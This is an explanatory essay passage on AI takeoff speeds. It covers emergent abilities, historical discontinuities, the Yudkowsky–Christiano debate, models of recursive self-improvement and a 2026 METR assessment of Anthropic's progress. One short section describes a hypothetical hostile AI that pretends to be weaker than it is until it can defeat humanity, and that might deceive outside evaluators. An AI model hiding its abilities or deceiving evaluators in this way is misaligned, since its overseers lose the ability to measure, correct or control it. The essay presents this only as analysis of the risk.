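An employer with only 50-step tasks would see AI go from useless to useful in about three years. But AI would take about a year longer to reach the same success rate each time the number of steps doubled, so an economy with tasks of many lengths would see a series of such changes instead of one large leap. The threshold premise implies a sudden arrival of superintelligence only if many important abilities depend on the same threshold.

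How much warning people get depends on what they measure. They can predict every number in the table if they track the error rate per step. But if they test only complete 50-step tasks, they could run 100 attempts in year 2 and have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no successes.

Steady growth can also have much larger effects in some years than in others. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about a debate on sudden progress, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When its IQ rises from 5 to 15, it produces a paper in a third-tier journal, but when its IQ rises from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The example is only illustrative, because IQ isn't a ratio scale and nobody could measure such a tripling.

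### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated whether language models make such leaps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it simply by extending the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, one of the paper's examples, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores jumped at about 13 billion parameters.

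Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from the scoring. The arithmetic tests gave no credit unless the whole answer was right. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly right answers, scores rose smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92 percent of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules that marked each answer either right or wrong.

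The result shows that a smooth measure can underlie an apparent leap, but the leap can still matter to users. For example, a bank can't use a transfer if only most of its digits are correct.

Later work found that scoring wasn't the whole explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by loss instead of size. On several tests, models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, then improved, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found a way to get some warning. Extra training on a task made the ability appear earlier in weaker models, and the paper used those results to predict when it would appear in models without that training. In the best case, the prediction worked for models with up to four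 times as much training compute as the weaker ones. With compute growing fivefold a year, that is about ten months' notice.

Ten months may be enough to prepare for a new skill in arithmetic, but the method requires a test for the ability that people are worried about. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes a related complaint about GPT-3 from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer. GPT-3's score on Penn Treebank, an old test of how well a model predicts text, roughly continued the existing trend, but researchers could not tell from the score at what point a model would stop being a toy and become useful. A forecaster could extend the trend to predict when models would reach any given score, and still not know when AI could invent a new weapon. Forecasters therefore cannot get a date from the threshold premise until someone finds where on the smooth curve the threshold lies.

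### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom have both argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, Yudkowsky puts a village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point because their brains share one design, although people tend to imagine them at opposite ends. If they are right, an AI that improves steadily could spend years below the human range and only a short time inside it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared AI progress to a train that passes the human station without stopping.

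This argument combines two claims: that AI progress won't slow down at the human level, and that AI will cross the human range quickly. Computer chess supports the first claim but contradicts the second. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program played at a beginner's Elo rating of about 800 in 1957, and in 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2,902, higher than any human rating on record. Crossing the human range therefore took 49 years, at about 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558, a gain of about 47 points a year after programs had passed the best humans. The 1957 rating is uncertain because AI Impacts couldn't find its original source, but even if it is off by a few hundred points, the crossing still took decades.

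Chess computers' odds of winning grew exponentially, but the climb from a rating of 800 to the human record of 2,882 was still slow. It requires about 17 doublings of the odds, which take about 55 years at the long-run average of one doubling every 3.2 years.

AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). In the strategy game StarCraft, AI Impacts (2020) estimates that it took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level. AI crossed the human range in labelling photographs faster than in either game (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*).

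| Field | Beginner level | Best human or expert level | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | – | – | About 20 years, to high professional level |
| Labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

The photograph result is less dramatic than it looks. For the beginner level, AI Impacts used the median error rate of five people who tried the task without training, which was 19 percent. For the expert level, it used the better of two trained annotators, who had an error rate of 5.1 percent. Halving the beginner error rate twice would therefore be enough to pass the expert level. Since hardly anyone practises labelling photographs, nobody knows how good a dedicated human could become. AI had also taken more than 14 years to reach the beginner level.

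Mathematics is a stronger example for Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In 2023 leading language models still made mistakes in multi-digit arithmetic. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could solve almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. People have practised mathematics for thousands of years, so an untested human range can't explain such fast progress.

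Faster growth in computing power may be part of the explanation. The computing power that chess programs used grew by an average of 38 percent a year, or about seven-millionfold over 49 years. Training compute now grows fivefold a year, and at that rate the same increase takes just under ten years. AI will therefore probably take less time to cross the human range in other fields than it took in the last century, although the compute needed differs from field to field.

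If AI crosses the range of human ability quickly, this matters mainly because it leaves less time for warning. A government that waited until AI was as good as an ordinary worker would have had 49 years to act in chess but only three in photograph labelling. The width of the range doesn't predict when AI will enter it. Even if AI crosses the range quickly in each field, superintelligence won't arrive until AI has done so in the slowest important one.

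### Leaps in the history of technology

Growth can also break from its trend when somebody finds a new method. To learn how common this is, AI Impacts collected historical cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure.

1. Collect candidates. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and by searching the web for abrupt graphs.
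2. Choose a measure with historical data, such as the height of the tallest building.
3. Estimate the earlier rate of progress, usually as linear or exponential.
4. Express each new record as years of progress at that rate, and subtract the years that actually passed. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years. The gain of 200 units represents 100 years of progress, so the discontinuity is 95 years.
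5. Classify the result. A discontinuity of at least ten years is "substantial" and one of at least a hundred is "large". It is "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial discontinuities in 20 of them. Thirty-nine of the discontinuities were large, but only 14 of those were also robust. Ten events caused those 14, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile.

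About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain leaps, so AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound on how often technologies leap, not an estimate. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found "big" discontinuities in 12. It gives a rough guess that four, or 8 percent, would remain after a closer look, and says that even this is probably too high.

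Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a new method producing a leap. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. In 1945 they jumped to about 4,500 times the power of TNT, equal to some seven thousand years of progress at the old rate. But AI Impacts found no clear leap in explosive power per dollar. Grace found that single features of a product generally leap more often than measures of its overall performance, with an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for features and 0.7 for all other measures. If AI follows this pattern, leaps will be more common on individual tests than in overall usefulness.

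Several of the leaps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. By then they were so much faster than ships that the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Similarly, an unpowered projectile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first intercontinental missile was bound to beat the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone who followed the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this leap.

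A leap may also signal faster growth afterwards. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If the pattern holds, a forecaster who sees AI leap ahead of its trend should reconsider the doubling time as well as move the starting point up.

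Two of the cases came from AI, and neither included a jump ten years ahead of the trend. The best rating of chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that Grace found a point four years ahead of the trend "eye-catching". AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest made deep learning popular, was only a few years ahead of the trend. *Performance trends in AI* (2017) describes 2012 as a break in the image recognition trend, but finds roughly linear progress over 2010–2016 when errors are plotted on a logarithmic scale.

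However, ten years is a very high threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a ten-year leap is 30 doublings, or a factor of a billion. A two-year leap would be six doublings, enough to take a horizon from 16 hours to about half a work-year overnight, yet AI Impacts wouldn't have counted it. The survey is good evidence against expecting a century of AI progress in one day, but much weaker evidence against a leap of a year or two, which could be enough to matter.

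### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the missing precursors

The best-known debate about sudden progress took place in 2021 between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano expected a gradual transition but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. He defined a gradual transition as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, output was doubling about every 25 years at the time. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, which people would notice.

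Christiano reasoned that before someone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly less powerful one that already has a large effect. In a long discussion with him, Yudkowsky accepted that there are always precursors but denied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining, but this had no practical effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 20 percent as well as their first successful aeroplane.

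Yudkowsky's main example was human evolution. Chimpanzees share most of the machinery of the human brain, but they haven't built even a small part of a civilisation. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release abilities that had gone unused. He argued that AI companies do select for usefulness, so they would already have found any easy improvement of that kind. Yudkowsky answered that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. A brain that evolved for making hand axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough to do it, which suggests that some designs bring many abilities at once.

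Christiano's reply weakens the analogy without refuting it. It explains why leaps should be rarer where many well-funded teams compete to improve the same thing, but it can't rule out that they have all missed a useful design. The blog post adds a calculation about timing. Modern humans appeared roughly seven million years after our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, which is about 1.4 percent of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of the history of AI research is about one year. The comparison is forced and deserves little weight, but it shows that progress can be gradual and still leave little time to react.

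Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what would count as gradual. Yudkowsky complained that after any surprise, somebody can find a measure on which progress was smooth. AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength, even though most of its techniques already existed. Christiano thought Yudkowsky overestimated the size of that jump, and that better-funded competition would have filled in the gap (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky). In a later exchange, they discussed EfficientZero, which reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, contradicted Christiano's view in an area where DeepMind had made a serious effort.

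The complaint is fair against anyone who picks the measure afterwards. Christiano offered to pick it beforehand, by predicting gradual change in jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark, and asked Yudkowsky to name a better measure if he thought these were wrong. That request is reasonable but hard for Yudkowsky to meet, because he expected the economy to stay on its usual path until a sufficiently powerful AI took over, so his forecast and Christiano's would look much alike for years.

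Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a small disagreement to bet on. Yudkowsky thought it somewhat more likely than Christiano did that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by about 2025. AI's gold-medal results that year slightly favour Yudkowsky's view, but fast progress on one contest is weak evidence about whether AI capability will leap suddenly.

Christiano and Yudkowsky can each cite developments since their debate as support. The ECI's nearly straight lines are what Christiano would expect of a field with a lot of money and competition. But nobody could have used those lines to predict when scores on ARC-AGI-3 would rise sharply, which was Yudkowsky's point.

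If Christiano is right, people will have a few years of obvious upheaval before superintelligence. He argued that a gradual transition means AI affects the world sooner, since weaker systems already have large effects. It doesn't mean superintelligence arrives later. If Yudkowsky is right, a calm economy is no evidence that superintelligence is far away, and a smooth capability curve can't predict when it will arrive.

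### Progress out of public view

Companies test models before releasing them, so the public sees progress late. If the delay is constant, the public still sees steady growth, only at a lower level. For example, if capability doubles every four months and every model comes out six months after it is ready, that level is always 2.8 times lower than the one insiders see. The public sees a leap when the delay changes. If a company releases nothing for a year and then releases its latest model, the public sees three doublings at once. Companies can track the steady growth in the meantime, as Anthropic does by including unreleased models in its AECI.

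Law and custom can also hide progress. Yudkowsky has seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before ordinary people can buy a self-driving car, because the car needs government approval. In that case, economic statistics would not show the danger in advance, although tests of the AI systems still could.

An AI system could hide its abilities from the company that built it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines a hostile AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. If it thinks it needs an IQ of 800 to defeat humanity, its best strategy is to pretend to be weaker for a year. Its real ability would grow exponentially throughout, but its measured ability would level off and then jump.

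These forms of secrecy reduce the warning outsiders get, but they don't change when superintelligence will arrive. If the AI itself conceals its abilities, its developers could get less warning too. Giving independent evaluators access to unreleased models would solve the problem of late releases, but a system that can deceive its developers might also deceive the evaluators.

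## When AI research speeds up AI research

Every doubling time measured so far comes from years when people did most of the AI research and AI companies kept hiring more of them. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If AI takes over the research, those doubling times may no longer apply.

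Extrapolating the trend could predict superintelligence too early or too late. Companies can't keep hiring at this pace. A company with 5,000 employees that doubled its staff every year would have about five million after ten years. If AI doesn't make up for the missing recruits, progress will slow and superintelligence will arrive later than the trend suggests. But once an AI system can do research as well as a person, a company can run a huge number of copies of it, and progress may become much faster than the trend.

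### When does the loop accelerate?

Most models of this feedback loop build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a team four times as large makes progress only twice as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, the same team's growth rate halves each time the software doubles.

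The condition for acceleration follows in four steps.

1. While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Software grows at a steady rate only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, so it doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. Call this ratio r.
2. Suppose AI then takes over all the research on a fixed set of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is now proportional to A.
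3. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β).
4. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the condition with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two such researchers on the same chips. The table shows what happens if each further doubling takes three times, twice or one and a half times as many papers as the one before.

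| Case | Papers needed for each doubling | r | Months each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 2, 6, 18, … | 0.63 | 2, 3, 4.5, … | 19 years |
| Exponential | 2, 4, 8, … | 1 | 2, 2, 2, … | 20 months |
| Accelerating | 2, 3, 4.5, … | 1.7 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, … | 7.5 months |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. Progress accelerates in the third because the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers they have to write, and mathematically the software would become infinitely efficient after eight months. The first doubling takes two months in every case, so it can't be used to tell which case applies.

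Even a feedback loop that slows over time can begin with a burst of progress, because automation adds many researchers at once. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guess that fully automating AI research could cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software then improves about thirtyfold in under a year, compared with fourfold in a full year at the old rate. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

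### Does software progress outpace the effort it needs?

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Forethought relies mainly on Epoch AI's work on image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. The median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, Epoch AI's central estimates ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

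Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these studies leave out. Better prompting and extra training after the main run multiply the gains from better training methods, which might up to double r. New abilities, which efficiency studies mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. But companies were also buying more chips during that period, and some of the progress may have come from the extra experiments those chips made possible. Assuming a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

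The values in this range lead to very different futures. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.5, the next three take two, four and eight months. If r is 2, the model reaches infinity in about three and a half months. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if people don't prevent it, but the adjustments that determine whether r is above or below 1 are largely guesses.

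Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion carry the burden of proof, because they predict that growth will stay extremely fast until machines exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs many excellent reasons. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch are soon gone. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more labour and money into that research.

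Chip research got harder, but the figures still suggest an r above 1. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times over that period. Research productivity fell eighteenfold while the pace of progress held steady, so research effort must have risen eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of roughly 5. Forethought reports similar estimates for hardware, about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics chips, though it warns that they may be too high. An r of 5 would have been more than enough for acceleration if chips alone could have done the research that improved them, but the work also needed engineers and factories.

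Thorstad's point about duration is harder to answer, because a return above 1 today doesn't show that the return will stay above 1 while software improves a thousandfold. Eth and Davidson agree that it must fall to zero at the physical limits of what a given set of chips can do, but see no reason for those limits to lie just above the human level. People vary widely in ability, and developers will probably train the first fully automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, so there should be room for improvement. These are reasons to expect the loop to run for some time, but a forecaster can't use them to work out how long.

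### Can more thinking replace more chips?

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. A million extra researchers may add little if the number of experiments they can run stays the same. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

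Forethought offers several ways around the shortage of computing power. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. AI researchers could also plan experiments better, stop them as soon as the answer is clear and extrapolate from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. These methods help only if results from small models carry over to large ones.

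There is evidence that some better algorithms help little without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others that found better algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, new algorithms would bring little benefit until companies had enough chips to use them. But researchers may have found mainly algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that suited it.

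The stock of chips probably won't stay fixed, either. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computing power and data. This second feedback loop makes acceleration easier, but construction speed limits how fast it can run. Political resistance can also slow it. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

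### How long one round of improvement takes

The simple model treats improvement as continuous, but AI companies build one system, use it to develop the next, and so on. Toby Ord examines what difference this makes in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time".

Ord objects that common models merge superexponential growth with growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. In the standard equation, capability grows at a rate proportional to some power of its present level, and any power above 1 produces both. But if capability A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, its doubling time keeps shrinking, yet capability never becomes infinite. A follows a double exponential, like the one in Kurzweil's appendix.

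This middle ground is narrow when growth is continuous, but it is the normal case when improvement comes in steps. If each generation takes six months, only four can arrive in two years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite at every date, however large the steps are. Capability can reach infinity only if generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, as in the speed explosion Chalmers described, where each cycle takes half as long as the one before.

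Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Some improvements are very quick, and an AI system might rewrite the software around it in seconds. But that changes only a small part of what makes the system good at research, so the gains would soon run out. Designing a better main training run takes months, and developing the next generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

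Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, the first takes six months to build, and each later one takes 25 percent less time than the one before. With no minimum build time, capability would become infinite at month 24. If every generation takes at least a month, the acceleration ends after seven generations, at about month 21, and capability then doubles every month. By month 24 it has risen to about a thousand times its starting level. A forecaster who assumed a constant six-month doubling time would have predicted a sixteenfold rise.

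Whether the limit delays superintelligence depends on how much capability superintelligence requires. If it requires a hundredfold increase, the limit makes no difference, because capability reaches that level before the acceleration ends. If it requires a millionfold increase, the limit delays it by about ten months. Ord stresses that growth can be dangerously fast without heading for infinity. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

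Training time could well set the lower limit. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use efficiency gains to shorten training as well as to build larger models. A thirtyfold gain could cut the next training run to a third of the length and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the system. This could sustain the acceleration for several generations. Ord expects such savings to run out eventually, which would end the acceleration but leave a much shorter doubling time than before.

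Ord's analysis also implies that early data are a limited guide to later growth. If monthly growth rises from 10 to 20 and then 30 percent, growth is superexponential, but it could continue that way forever without reaching infinity. A feedback loop's return may be above 1 today and fall below 1 next year, and a weak loop may strengthen. Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, since these would show how much room for acceleration remains.

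### Cheaper work and harder work

In the simple model, doubling the efficiency of the software counts as doubling the number of researchers. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

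Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into two quantities. Efficiency is how much research work a given amount of computing power can do on tasks AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform. He assumes that research needs every kind of task and that extra work on one only partly makes up for a lack of work on another.

This example applies his formula to a company whose 100 human researchers would produce 100 units of research on their own. It uses an elasticity of 0.5, which means that tasks substitute only weakly for one another.

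| Total AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to 900 researchers | 360 units | 1,000 units |
| Equal to 9,000 researchers | 396 units | 9,100 units |

Making AI ten times more efficient barely helps while it can do only half the tasks, because people still have to do the rest. Making it able to do nearly everything helps more, but output then stops at 1,000 units, the combined labour of the people and the AI. Only the two improvements together produce a very large gain. Tadepalli proves that progress accelerates in the long run only if AI's efficiency and the share of tasks it can do both grow fast enough, and that the slower of the two determines the pace.

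Efficiency and capability each have their own r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by a growth rate of 0.86 for research staff (both on a logarithmic scale) and gets 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he gets 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published range of estimates, and both values of r were above 1 in 49 percent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to support a precise one.

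His more robust result is that efficiency limited the loop more than the time horizon did in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest did. The growth rate of the time horizon made little difference. The horizon chart that forecasters most often extend therefore tracks the factor less likely to hold the loop back.

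The capability estimate is also the more fragile one. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that research tasks have the same spread of lengths as 96 of METR's test tasks. On those assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. He argues that the success rate used to define the horizon doesn't matter, because METR originally found the same doubling time at 50 and 80 percent. But judging by the published success rates on tasks that OpenAI's own researchers delegated in 2026, the 50 percent horizon grew much faster than the 80 percent horizon. If research needs an 80 percent success rate, the capability return could be far below 3.45.

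His model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop.

The split between capability and efficiency makes it harder to say what is growing exponentially. When AI gets better at a task it can already do, Tadepalli counts the improvement as a gain in efficiency, because he treats one excellent result as equivalent to several adequate ones. His capability measure is the share of research tasks that AI can do, so it cannot exceed 100 percent. Neither quantity measures how far an AI system exceeds the best human researcher, so knowing the doubling time of either one would not be enough to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

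### Is the loop strong enough yet?

A company that announces the start of recursive self-improvement may mean one of several very different things. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham explain in a note for METR (2026) that some people use the term for any help that AI gives to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for feedback strong enough to make growth superexponential. AI already helps with AI research, so it meets the loosest of these definitions.

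Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the feedback could sustain an acceleration without more people or computing power. They measure AI capability with the ECI and derive a simple test from their estimates.

1. The efficiency of AI algorithms has tripled each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled. For AI to keep up that pace without outside help, each tripling of efficiency has to triple research effort.
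2. With training compute held constant, a threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points to the ECI (6.5 × ln 3).
3. Those 7 points must therefore triple research effort, which takes about 15 percent per point, compounded continuously.

The test gives the same answer whether capability is the ECI or its exponential, so it avoids the usual dispute about the scale.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude's ECI score had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, 7 points raise research effort 1.9-fold instead of threefold, so progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.

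The 9 percent average is probably too high. Engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because research also depends on experiments. But an average may understate the gain from the latest models. If the first 8 points raised engineers' productivity by only 10 percent and the other 8 produced the rest of the fourfold gain, each of those later points raised it by more than 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, citing OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

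Naam, who is more sceptical, cites the same model for his estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger. Much of the difference could come from different estimates of how much AI raises productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those figures, the same test implies that the loop would have to be 3.6 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. However, technical workers in general may benefit less from AI than the engineers who build it.

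Naam argues more broadly that impressive gains in AI bring sharply diminishing returns. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and each further improvement is harder to find. AI may therefore have to become much better at research just to prevent a slowdown. This explains how AI could write most of a company's code while the trend in its models' capability stayed the same. Naam still expects very rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology, and he accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

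Progress could still accelerate despite the steady trend, because the feedback might become strong only when AI can do the last few research tasks that people now do. For the company with 100 researchers in the earlier example, raising the automated share from 50 to 99 percent increased output 23-fold when AI labour was plentiful. A company could therefore see little acceleration for years and then a great deal. Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Their calculation is evidence that no such acceleration had begun by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about what will happen in 2028.

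### Which abilities would accelerate?

The people in this dispute often model different things. Thorstad doubts that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow explosively. Eth and Davidson model how much cognitive work a fixed set of chips can do, and Cunningham and colleagues model the efficiency of algorithms. Naam asks whether better AI can produce still better AI fast enough for the process to sustain itself. Software efficiency could accelerate for a year, as Eth and Davidson consider plausible, without the explosion in general intelligence that Thorstad doubts.

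Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could become superhuman at optimising code and training runs, where a computer can check the results, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge. Ord similarly doubts that today's systems would excel in fields without a clear way to rate their answers, even with unlimited computing power.

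An acceleration could also stall within AI research itself, because one slow stage limits the whole process, as in other jobs. If AI can improve only one of two training processes that use equal amounts of computing power, training becomes at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the work and progress then slows until the other parts catch up. Anyone who extrapolated from a doubling time measured during a spurt would predict superintelligence too early.

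But narrow progress can sometimes remove the obstacle to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, discovers an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while in use. A system using that algorithm could learn skills for which little training data exists. Nobody can tell from the current growth rate of narrow capabilities whether or when AI will make such a discovery.

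## A worked case: the forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026 several well-known forecasters brought their dates for highly capable AI forward, some by years, and most gave the same reason. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI itself. Five days later the AI Futures Project used the assessment to forecast when AI would take over AI research. Unlike Altman's public forecasts, the November forecasts name the quantity that is supposed to be growing, so readers can check each step from the measurement to the date.

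### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They had test scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, staff numbers and code, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

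The main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence it could not publish, is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This wider range is sensible because a confidence interval for a slope doesn't cover the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

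METR limits the claim to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warns that "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up as much.

METR estimated a larger speed-up than the 1.7 given in Anthropic's release documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and said this was because it had included three newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training these models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. The training runs ended only a month or two apart, but a company can train several models at once, so this doesn't mean a generation of AI now takes a month or two to build.

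### Twice as fast, but not twice as capable

It makes sense to say that progress on the ECI is twice as fast as before, even though calling one model "twice as capable" as another has no meaning on its scale. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19. Doubling every score and adding 100 would change the yearly gains to 20 and 38, but their ratio would still be 1.9.

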